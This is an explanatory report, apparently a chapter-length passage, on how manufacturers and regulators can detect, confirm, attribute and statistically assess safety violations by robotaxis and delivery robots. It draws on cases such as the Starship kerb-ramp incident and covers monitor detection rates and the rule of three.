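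A car can also register a crash without reporting it. The Autopilot investigation found that Tesla received crash data only if the car had a suitable mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Even then, the data came mostly from crashes that had set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that protects pedestrians from the hood. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, that Tesla had not learned of through its telemetry.

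During testing, a human safety driver fills some of these gaps. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing self-driving data, describes safety drivers logging errors that did not affect the driving, such as the car detecting an object that was not there. A company loses these logs when it removes the driver, just as its fleet starts to grow.

### Ways to find what the triggers missed

Some perception failures leave traces. Perren and colleagues suggest triggers for objects that appear and disappear, change type rapidly or seem to move in physically impossible ways. These triggers could flag a cyclist whom the software repeatedly loses and re-detects, but not one it never detects.

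In random sampling, the car saves clips at random times, regardless of what it perceives, and analysts check them for violations that the triggers missed. This gives the company an unbiased picture of ordinary driving but works poorly for rare events. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives 45,000 hours a day, so saving one minute in every thousand would still leave 45 hours of recordings to review each day. A brief violation that happens once in 10,000 hours would occur four or five times a day across the fleet, but the sample would include one only about every seven months. Sampling more heavily near schools at the start and end of the day would help catch violations involving school buses, and the car would need only a map and a clock to do it.

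Once a recording is on a server, the company can process it again with a larger model that does not have to run in real time. This model can also use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a shape is ambiguous at 60 m but clearly a child at 15 m, the model can trace the child back through the earlier frames and compare the result with what the car detected at the time. But it can only process what the car saved, and it cannot recover a pedestrian completely obscured by glare. It may also miss the same things as the smaller model if both learned from similar images.

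Another vehicle may have had a better view. Two robotaxis from the same fleet could compare what they detected at the same junction. Aslam and colleagues mention research that combines data from connected vehicles and roadside sensors to check a driving system as it runs, and they regard this as an extra layer of safety when it is available. It usually won't be available on a quiet street at night, and competing companies have little reason to share their recordings.

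A car can also record inputs that differ from its training data. Aslam and colleagues built one monitor that starts a recording when it finds an unfamiliar object, and another that starts one when several perception models disagree. When the first monitor raises an alarm, the car can switch to simpler software that groups lidar points by size and shape, and so may detect an obstacle it wasn't trained to recognise. But like unusual behaviour, an unfamiliar scene is often harmless, and cars also make mistakes around familiar things such as school buses.

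Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, note that the correct answers are often unavailable while a machine-learning system is running. Developers therefore monitor statistical changes in the system's inputs and outputs instead of measuring its accuracy directly. A sudden drop in the number of pedestrians that a fleet detects might mean that its cameras are getting worse, or just that it is raining.

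Only people will discover some of the remaining violations. Perren and colleagues suggest that staff inspect the car daily and, if they find unexplained damage, search the data recorded since the previous inspection. The car would then need to keep at least a thin record for a whole day, about 2.7 GB at the rate assumed earlier. Driving over someone's foot might not trigger an alert or dent the car, so they also suggest a hotline for the public and reports from the police. Of the 80 possible violations in NHTSA's investigation of FSD by December 2025, 62 came from driver complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and 4 from the media, according to Electrek (2026).

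### What developers report doing

There is little public information about which of these methods companies use. The best survey evidence is Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, but its answers date from April to June 2019. Only 34 people answered the question about monitoring systems while they run. Their most common answers were:

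- checking that variables stay within expected ranges (29%);
- monitoring requirements (21%);
- checking that commanded actions had the intended result (16%).

The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but no whole number out of 34 gives 16%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figures are probably shares of all the answers given. If so, more than 21% of respondents may have monitored requirements.

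Checking whether each variable stays in its normal range can reveal an overheating motor or an impossible speed, but a car can cross a solid line with every variable in range. The survey is weak evidence about today's robotaxis because 40% of respondents came from the space industry and 9% from the automotive industry, and only 12% of the autonomous components it covered used machine learning.

More recent accounts suggest that practice is still uneven. Naveed and colleagues found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face. In Europe, the assessment of automated driving systems in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The quotation refers to a shared assessment system, and individual companies may do much more privately.

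### Owners, bystanders and borders

A company that sells its machines, unlike one that runs its own robotaxis, usually needs the buyer's cooperation to collect data. An owner can disconnect a household robot from the internet, and a factory may keep its robots off outside networks to protect trade secrets. The manufacturer then receives data only from customers willing to share it, and their machines may not be typical. If careful owners are more likely to share, for example, the fleet will look safer than it is.

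In the EU, the Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data that their use generates, and a manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data. This contract can be part of the terms of sale. In the US, federal law makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to read it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. The law does not cover the other telemetry that a car uploads.

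The machines also record bystanders, who have not agreed to any terms of sale. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, video of a recognisable passer-by is personal data. The company needs a legal basis for recording it, and should not collect more than its purpose requires or keep it longer than necessary. A clip of a near miss is fairly easy to justify on safety grounds. It is harder to justify keeping thousands of hours of random street scenes in case a better model later finds something in them, although the company needs random samples to find out what its triggers miss.

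As with household robots, hiding people's identities in recordings can remove evidence, such as whether a pedestrian looked towards the car before stepping out. Automated review does not always keep recordings private. A June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) describes Tesla workers who labelled road markings and other information in videos from cars with FSD.

National laws can also keep a manufacturer from combining its data. China treats video of a vehicle's surroundings as "important data" if it contains faces or number plates, and such data must stay in the country unless it passes an official security assessment. A foreign manufacturer may therefore need a separate team and computers in China. If three examples of a problem occur there and three occur elsewhere, neither team might notice the pattern.

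### The "ethical black box"

Robots outside the car industry often have no equivalent of a crash recorder. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes equipping all robots and autonomous systems with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant details of the machine's internal state. Investigators could use it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. According to the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford, the name "ethical black box" reflects a belief that deploying social robots without one would be irresponsible.

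The researchers have since built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). It covers a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. They also presented the standard to robotics experts and policy makers at a round table with a British parliamentary group. The standard is voluntary, and tests on two small robots are a poor guide to the cost of recording data from a machine with many cameras.

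It is also uncertain how much such a recorder needs to store. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues proposed experiments to find out what data would help people investigate accidents between humans and robots. For example, a record of motor commands might show that a robot arm moved towards someone, but not whether the person had reached into its path.

An ethical black box is mainly a tool for investigating accidents that someone already knows about. A manufacturer could use it to detect violations only if the robot also had triggers and a way to send the recordings back. Without these, a household robot could fully record a near miss without anyone reading the record.

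## What counts as evidence that a machine violated a principle?

A recording of a machine's behaviour does not by itself establish a violation. Someone has to work out what happened, what caused it and whether other machines do the same. Evidence of a violation therefore comes at four levels:

- A flagged event is one that a trigger, a complaint or a police notice suggests may be a violation.
- A confirmed event is one that someone has checked, establishing what the machine and the people around it did.
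- An attributable violation is a confirmed event that broke a principle because of the machine's design or software, and not because of something another person did.
- A pattern is the same violation, from the same cause, recurring across the fleet.

### A delivery robot at the kerb

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship delivery robot in the kerb ramp, the slope wheelchairs use to move between road and pavement. She wrote on Twitter that it had "trapped" her. According to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019), the company and the university paused robot testing the same day.

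Her complaint made this a flagged event. The robot's own triggers might never have flagged it, because the robot was standing still and touched nobody. Starship apologised and explained that its robots were not intended to wait on kerb ramps.

Starship then watched the robot's video, confirmed the event, and withdrew the apology because Ackerman had got past "without stopping". She replied that she had still had to change her path, and that the time it took was irrelevant because the robot should not have been there. They disagreed more about the principle than the facts. The robot complied if the principle is "do not make wheelchair users stop", but not if it is "keep kerb ramps clear", which Starship's own account of where its robots should wait supports. If a company chooses the principle after watching the video, it can pick one that its machine followed.

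To attribute the violation, the company needs to know why the robot was on the ramp. Starship updated its maps to leave more room at that intersection, which suggests that the mapped waiting spot had been too close to the ramp. This would be a design fault, unless someone had parked the robot there.

Starship also promised to review other intersections on the campus, which it would have to do to find a pattern. It could search its maps for waiting places that overlap ramps, then search its location records for robots that waited there as someone approached. On the same day, another wheelchair user got stuck behind a Starship robot on a pavement. Her case is probably part of a different pattern, because moving the waiting places would not have helped her.

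### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish about the kerb | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's log | Where the robot stood, for how long, and what it detected and planned | Whether its detections were correct |
| The robot's raw video | Who was in view and what they did | Why the robot stayed where it was |
| Outside cameras | How the robot and the people moved, including anyone its sensors missed | What the software detected, and what happened before filming began |
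| Police notices and reports | That an officer saw or recorded an event at a certain time and place | The technical cause |
| Complaints | How the behaviour affected someone | Exact distances and times, and how common the behaviour is |
| Replay in simulation | Whether a different map or different software would have kept the ramp clear | Anything the original recording left out |

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded scene to the software and change one thing, such as where the robot waits. The result becomes less reliable as the simulated robot departs from what the real one did. If the robot had waited a metre to the left, Ackerman might have taken another route, but the recording contains only the route she took.

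Complaints help reveal what kinds of problem occur, but they are a poor measure of how common those problems are. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that a petition against the robots had received over 350 incident reports by December 8, 2025, according to the petition's website. About 100 robots operate in the city. In Santa Monica, where one company runs 50 to 100, the official in charge told Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that complaints were "pretty infrequent". Chicago's robots may behave worse, but a campaign had also invited people there to report them. The reports are still useful for deciding what to look for. CBS News found that their biggest theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing.

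Bystanders' videos have a similar bias. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* analyses 117 TikTok videos. Such videos can reveal kinds of encounter that a company had not thought of, but people seldom post a video of a robot passing without incident, so the collection can't show how often things go wrong.

Police reports can preserve details that would otherwise be lost. According to one obtained by 404 Media (*Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian company offered promo codes to apologize*), a Starship robot knocked over a university employee, began to drive away, and then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. If the officer did not see the collision, however, the report is only as reliable as the witnesses' accounts.

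### What the machine believed and what was there

If Starship's log of the software's world model had shown no person near the ramp, either nobody was there or the robot had failed to detect someone, and the video can show which. But a video of a wheelchair user approaching a stationary robot does not show whether the software failed to detect her or detected her and kept the robot in place anyway. Engineers would fix the first fault in the perception software and the second in the software that plans the robot's movements, so they need both records.

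On September 12, 2025, in West Hollywood, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed a Serve Robotics robot as it repeatedly swerved into the path of his mobility scooter and braked, causing the scooter to hit it. His video showed what the robot did but not why. Serve examined the incident and concluded that a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way to them had instead made the robot block him, according to The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025).

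Serve also stated that the robot had come to a full stop. In KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney said it backed into him after the first impact. Both accounts could be true if they describe successive moments. A record of the robot's wheel speed, matched to the video, should show whether it stopped, reversed, or did both.

Raw video is closer to the facts than a world model, but it still comes from the machine's own sensors. In March 2026 another Serve robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. The company's chief executive explained in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that the glass was difficult to see in the robot's video. The broken glass was better evidence than the video that a pane had been there.

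### Who or what caused it?

Six kinds of cause could put a robot in a kerb ramp, and each would leave different evidence:

- Design: the map or the software chose the ramp as a waiting place, and would choose it again in a replay.
- The operator: the company running the robots sent this one somewhere it was not approved to work, which dispatch records should show.
- Remote staff: someone at a distance told the robot to wait there, so the remote assistance log contains the instruction.
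- Modification by the owner: someone fitted a larger box that covers a sensor, or altered the software, so the robot no longer matches the manufacturer's specification.
- Another road user: a badly parked car left the robot nowhere else to stand, or a pedestrian pushed it, which video or motion data may show.
- Intrusion: an attacker sent the robot commands, which may appear in the log without a matching session by authorised staff.

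An investigator can test each cause by asking whether the robot would still have blocked the ramp without it. Often the answer is no for more than one cause. For example, a parked car may have filled the usual waiting place, but the designers should have expected parked cars and given the robot somewhere else to go.

Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot hit another Chicago bus shelter. The events looked alike, but the companies gave different causes. Serve's chief executive blamed the simultaneous failure of three sensors, and the company programmed its robots to slow down near shelters. Coco blamed poor light and a remote worker who had chosen to steer around a post by going through the shelter, and it retrained its staff.

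These are the companies' own explanations, and they affect what each company has to fix. If Coco is right, its driving software may not have been at fault. But if its robots accept any route that a remote worker draws, even through a shelter, Coco chose to design them that way. Blaming the worker should not end the investigation, particularly when the manufacturer employs the worker.

A company searching for patterns should still include events it attributes to other people. Perren and colleagues suggest sorting crash totals by characteristics relevant to blame, so that a run of rear-end collisions would stand out.

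### What would a careful person have done?

Once investigators find the cause, they must still judge whether the behaviour was wrong. Under the British benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver, they would consider what such a driver would have done in the machine's place with the information available at the time. For a delivery robot, the equivalent might be a careful person pushing a trolley, who would probably wait beside the ramp.

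The result depends on when the imagined person takes over. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A driver who reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

10 × 1 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 18.3 m

to stop, and so would also have hit the pedestrian. But a careful driver might have noticed children between the parked cars and already slowed to 7 m/s. That driver needs only about 11.1 m and stops in time. A reviewer who starts the comparison when the pedestrian steps out will clear the car, while one who starts it five seconds earlier may not.

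Reviewers are also likely to judge more harshly when they know someone got hurt. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge a city's precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking more precautions.

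The opposite error is probably more common with near misses. When nobody is hurt, risky behaviour can look acceptable, and Starship's withdrawn apology may be an example. A company can reduce both errors by ending each clip before the outcome and mixing in clips of uneventful journeys. Reviewers decide what a careful person would do next before anyone tells them what happened. This helps only if they don't already know the case, so it would have been difficult with Chaney's video, which had over 26 million views within two weeks.

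### How much proof is enough?

One credible complaint, even if unproven, is enough for an engineer to move a machine's waiting place away from a ramp, because the change does little harm if the complaint turns out to be wrong. A larger software change needs stronger evidence, since it could introduce new faults.

A regulator can usually open an inquiry on suspicion, because an inquiry is meant to find out what happened. A sanction requires stronger evidence. In Britain, an authority would normally have to find that a failure more likely than not occurred before fining a company for it. Prosecutors who charge a company with hiding safety information must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

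Perren and colleagues recommend basing the size of a sanction on the risk that the investigation reveals, rather than on how badly the event ended. They model this on advice from Britain's health and safety regulator, which suggests that organisations prioritise near misses by how likely they are to recur and how bad they could be. A robot that strands a wheelchair user in traffic could get someone killed, so the kerb event might deserve a serious response even though Ackerman got past. If a company provides too little information to assess the risk, the regulator may have to impose a heavier sanction as a precaution, which gives the company a reason to keep good records.

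The threat of sanctions can also discourage companies from reporting. British aviation deals with this by generally not prosecuting inadvertent breaches that the regulator learns of only through the reporting scheme, unless they involve gross negligence. Perren and colleagues acknowledge that the system for vehicles would use the same reports to prevent accidents and to support sanctions, and that these aims may conflict.

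In an American negligence claim, the standard is again "more likely than not", but the claimant must also prove that the company failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost and that this failure caused the claimant harm. Ackerman's complaint was good evidence for changing a map, but it would have been a weak basis for damages because she reported no injury.

### Can an accident prove negligence?

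*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) argues that people who sue over a robot will not have to find the fault among millions of lines of code. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing itself speaks"), a rule that lets courts infer negligence from the accident. The rule comes from an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. Nobody could show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

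The modern American version for products has two conditions. The accident must be a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale. Casey compares a robot's software to the warehouse. Investigators do not have to look inside the software, because the robot's sensors record the events leading up to the accident. They first look for negligence by the people involved, and if they find none, they infer that the robot was at fault.

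Casey's evidence is that investigators already do something like this. California recorded 86 crashes of cars in autonomous mode between 2014 and September 2018, and according to Casey, every one ended with an allocation of fault. The automated system was to blame in two. But manufacturers had to write the public reports on these crashes, so the count of two partly reflects their own accounts.

One reply is that recordings make the inference unnecessary. If the log and video show a robot reversing into someone on the ground, the claimant can use them as ordinary evidence. Casey's argument partly supports this, because in most of his cases investigators simply read a detailed record. He keeps the traditional inference for accidents that remain unexplained, where the manufacturer would have to produce evidence in its favour or risk paying.

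The reply seems right about well-recorded accidents, but claimants most need help with poorly recorded ones. A robot that fails to detect someone may save no data about the accident, and the manufacturer holds whatever data it does save. Under Casey's rule, a manufacturer would gain less from missing data, because it would have less evidence to rebut the inference against it.

Records cannot settle every dispute about fault. In December 2017 a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes at 12 mph, returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist for passing unsafely, but he sued, alleging that the car had driven negligently. A perfect recording would show where both vehicles were, but the court would still have to decide who should have given way.

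The inference also works only when such accidents rarely happen without a defect. Driving through a bus shelter probably qualifies. Blocking a kerb ramp is less likely to qualify, because people leave bins, bicycles and parcels in ramps every day.

### Do near misses predict harm?

Manufacturers can study far more harmless events than accidents, but harmless events are useful warnings only if they are related to harm. Traffic researchers distinguish ordinary interactions from conflicts, in which road users are heading towards a collision, and near misses, which are conflicts serious enough to deserve a safety review. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), many datasets can supply interactions, but far fewer can support credible near-miss labels, which require precise, unbroken records of how each road user moved.

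Hard braking is easier to record than crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia, using ten years of police-reported crashes and one month of braking data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did.

Road segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for factors such as road type, ramps and number of lanes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17) but only about 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but they differ too much for a manufacturer to apply one state's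 conversion rate in the other.

The study is about dangerous roads. One freeway merge in California had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking, probably because traffic from several ramps crosses there within about 100 metres. Because the study compares roads rather than drivers, it does not show that a robotaxi fleet that brakes hard more often than another will crash more often on the same roads. The cars in the study were also ordinary ones, not robotaxis.

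Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Exceeding a speed limit by one mile an hour on an empty road may meet neither condition. A robot blocking a kerb ramp seems to meet the first, since the same obstruction could kill a wheelchair user if a car were coming. A company with enough robots could test the correlation by checking whether people get hurt in the places where its robots block ramps most often.

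## How many violations would a monitor miss across a whole fleet?

A manufacturer can study only the near misses and violations that its monitor finds. The number the monitor misses depends on its detection rate, the share of real violations it finds. The number of useless alerts depends on its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags.

### Why most alerts are false

In the hypothetical example used throughout this section, a company's robotaxis meet 5,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally pass one in every 1,000, or five a week. The company's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

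| In an average week | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No violation | 50 | 4,945 | 4,995 |

The monitor misses one violation every two weeks. It also raises about 54 alerts a week. Only about 8% of them are real, because the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless encounters and there are 999 of those for every violation.

The share of encounters that are violations is called the base rate. When it falls, so does the share of alerts that are real. If the company improved its software until the cars passed only one bus in 10,000, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real, even though the monitor worked as well as before. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every violation may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. If they dismissed one real violation in five, the company would find only 72% of violations (0.9 × 0.8), not 90%.

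A reviewer can get through 54 alerts in a day or two, but some rules apply far more often than the one about school buses. If software checks a rule on following distance a million times a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 false alerts daily. A team reviewing 300 records a day, as Tesla did for NHTSA, would fall at least 700 alerts further behind every day.

To reduce the load, engineers can merge consecutive alerts, since a car that follows too closely for a minute may fail hundreds of checks in a row. They can also raise the threshold for an alert, though the monitor would then miss more violations. Or they can pass each alert to a slower, more careful check. If that check kept 95% of the real school bus violations and removed 90% of the false alarms, reviewers would see about nine alerts a week, nearly half of them real, and the overall detection rate would fall only to 85.5%.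 This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they both rely on the same camera images.

### Did the fix work?

Suppose the company releases new software to stop the violations, and its monitor finds none in the following week. If the fix had changed nothing, the monitor would still have found five on average. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. With λ = 5, this chance is 0.7%, so the fix probably had some effect.

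That result assumes that the monitor finds every violation. If it finds only one in five, the company would have expected to see one violation, and the chance of a clean week even with no improvement is 37% (e^(−1)). The company would need three clean weeks to reduce that chance to 5%, a conventional limit for treating a result as more than luck.

| Detection rate | Violations found per week without a fix | Chance of a clean week if nothing changed | Clean weeks needed to reach about 5% |
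|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 78% | 12 |

Even three weeks with no detected violations would not show that the problem had gone. If the fix only halved the number of violations, a monitor that finds one in five would still have a 22% chance of finding none in three weeks.

The company's estimate of five violations a week may also be wrong. If it comes from a single week in which the company found five, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. At 1.6 a week, a perfect monitor would find no violations in about 20% of weeks, even if the company had fixed nothing.

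Counting encounters is safer than counting weeks, because three weeks without a violation during the school holidays are not evidence that a fix worked. The company should also check where the violations happened. If all five occurred at one awkward bus stop, they were not independent, and they may have ended because the bus changed its route. But a single new violation is enough to show that a fix is incomplete, which is why the incidents after Waymo's school bus update drew NHTSA's attention.

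### What a clean record can show

The same reasoning gives a limit on how often violations could be happening when a monitor has found none. If each encounter has a probability p of a violation, the chance of no violations in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If no events occur in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 5,000 clean encounters, the company could claim a rate below 3 in 5,000, or about one in 1,700.

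A monitor with detection rate d finds a violation in an encounter with probability pd, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

With d = 0.2, a week in which the monitor finds no violations supports only the claim that the rate is below three in 1,000. The rate before the fix was one in 1,000, already below that limit, so the fix may have had no effect. After three such weeks the limit falls to one in 1,000, which agrees with the table. If the monitor finds one violation instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

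*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, the company would also have to state how likely it thought various rates were before it saw the record.

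### Estimating the detection rate

The correction is useful only if the company knows d. The company can't work out d from the monitor's alerts alone, because the alerts don't include the violations it missed.

One solution is to plant test cases. Engineers could edit recordings of harmless school bus encounters so that the car passes while the stop arm is out, feed them to the monitor, and count how many it flags. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) ran a similar test on a language model that read companies' crash reports to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Jang edited 50 reports in twelve ways, each of which had a known correct effect on the model's rating. When an edit added a reason to call the police, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, the model moved its rating the right way in 94–100% of cases. But irrelevant edits,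 such as renaming the company, changed its rating about 18% of the time.

Planted cases are often easier than real ones, and they test only the mistakes that someone thought of. Jang also asked the model which vehicle had struck the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 real crashes, but the model identified only seven of them (27%). Companies had written the reports, and the model tended to adopt their framing even though it was instructed to use only the point of contact. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 12% to 48%.

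A test of one step also does not measure losses at the other steps. In 512 of the crashes that Jang examined, a separate field named a police agency. The model rated 237 of these as not reportable because the written account never mentioned the police, and no improvement to the model would have recovered that information. In a fleet, if the cars save data on 80% of violations, the monitor flags 90% of those, and reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged ones, the company finds about 65% of violations. The formula should use this combined rate as d.

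Random audits can test more of this chain, because people check encounters whether or not the monitor flagged them. But these audits are slow when violations are rare. In the school bus example, about 4,950 encounters a week raise no alert, and they contain half a violation on average. A team that checked 500 of them a week would find a missed violation about once in 20 weeks. If each encounter takes a minute to check, one person would need about 83 hours to review all 5,000, and would probably find only about five violations. If the monitor had flagged four of the five, its detection rate could still be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Auditors can learn more in the same time by concentrating on encounters the monitor nearly flagged, as long as they adjust for this when they calculate the rate. An audit can examine only what the cars recorded, unless someone also watches from the roadside.

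On-board monitors that can intervene are harder to audit. If a monitor brakes the car and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that analysts must then reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on their simulation.

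Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that record a monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from misses, because they found that even a cautious analysis of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Suppose a monitor should have intervened in ten of 50,000 decisions and made four errors overall, an accuracy above 99.99%. Its detection rate was 100% if all four errors were false alarms, but 60% if all four were misses.

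### Comparing two sources

A company can also estimate d by comparing its monitor with a separate source of reports, such as police notices or complaints. Suppose that over some months the monitor finds 40 violations, the public reports 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the violations the public reported. If it also found half of all violations, d is 50% and the total is 40/0.5 = 80, of which 30 would be on neither list.

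This works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that the violations the public reports are no easier or harder for the monitor to find than the rest. That is often untrue, because conspicuous violations in good light are easier for both. For example, suppose a fleet commits 50 violations by day and 50 by night:

- By day the monitor finds 40 and the public reports 20, of which the monitor has found 16.
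- By night the monitor finds ten and the public reports none.

The company would calculate a detection rate of 16/20, or 80%, and a total of about 63 violations. The true figures are 50% and 100. Calculating the rate separately for day and night would correct the daytime estimate but give no estimate for the night, when nobody reported anything.

The company must also keep the sources separate. If a police notice prompts staff to search the recordings, any violation they find should not count as one that the monitor detected. Since every method of estimating d has errors, it seems prudent to use several and put the lowest credible value into the formula.

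### What a software update does to the record

The rule of three assumes that the violation rate stays the same throughout the record. A software update can change the rate, so encounters from before the update may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Suppose the robotaxi company updates its software every two weeks, and its cars have 10,000 encounters between updates. With a detection rate of 90%, a clean record for one version supports an upper limit of about one violation in 3,000 encounters. With a detection rate of 20%, the limit is one in 667, so the company could never show that a version was better than the original rate of one in 1,000 before replacing it.

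An update can also change the detection rate. If it makes the cars better at recognising stop arms, and the monitor relies on the same perception software, the company may find more violations even though its cars commit fewer.

Sources disagree about how much evidence from earlier software versions the company can keep using. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires evidence from the same version. It says that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software is largely unusable, because engineers can't explain the models well enough to know what an update changed.

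Zhao and colleagues take a middle position, in which the value of the old record depends on how confident an assessor is that the new version is no worse. They start with an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers in terms of deaths. Under their method, which assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the assessor has stated, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people. The company then updates the software:

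| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong confidence in the old version's design and has stated only a weaker belief about the new one. Even a 1% doubt about an update requires 19 million miles on the road, so evidence that an update is harmless, such as tests that rerun old recordings on the new software, can replace a lot of driving.

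A change in conditions has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer with fewer hazards. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for only as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helped less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

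Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers, because splitting them would leave too little data on each release. It notes that researchers routinely group different versions of other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to test whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether last week's release is safe. Waymo relies on pre-release checks for that.

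The rule of three is still useful as a best case. A safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends checking whether a claim would hold if nothing had changed and all the evidence were relevant. If a company's record is too short even under those assumptions, the company has not shown what it claims.

### Why rare harms need so many miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

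3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so they argued that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

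Showing that a fleet is modestly safer takes more miles than showing that it is no worse, and RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which is calculated directly from the probability of seeing no deaths.

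Zhao and colleagues object that RAND's calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Their own method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence in the design is strong, but 476 million, more than RAND's figure, if that confidence is only 10%. It therefore helps only companies that already have good evidence from other sources.

Large fleets have since shortened the time needed. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million miles in the 2016 calculation. At the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, over 4 million miles a week, its fleet would cover that distance in less than 16 months. But the calculation assumed unchanged software and no deaths, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it drives.

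### The latest crash comparisons

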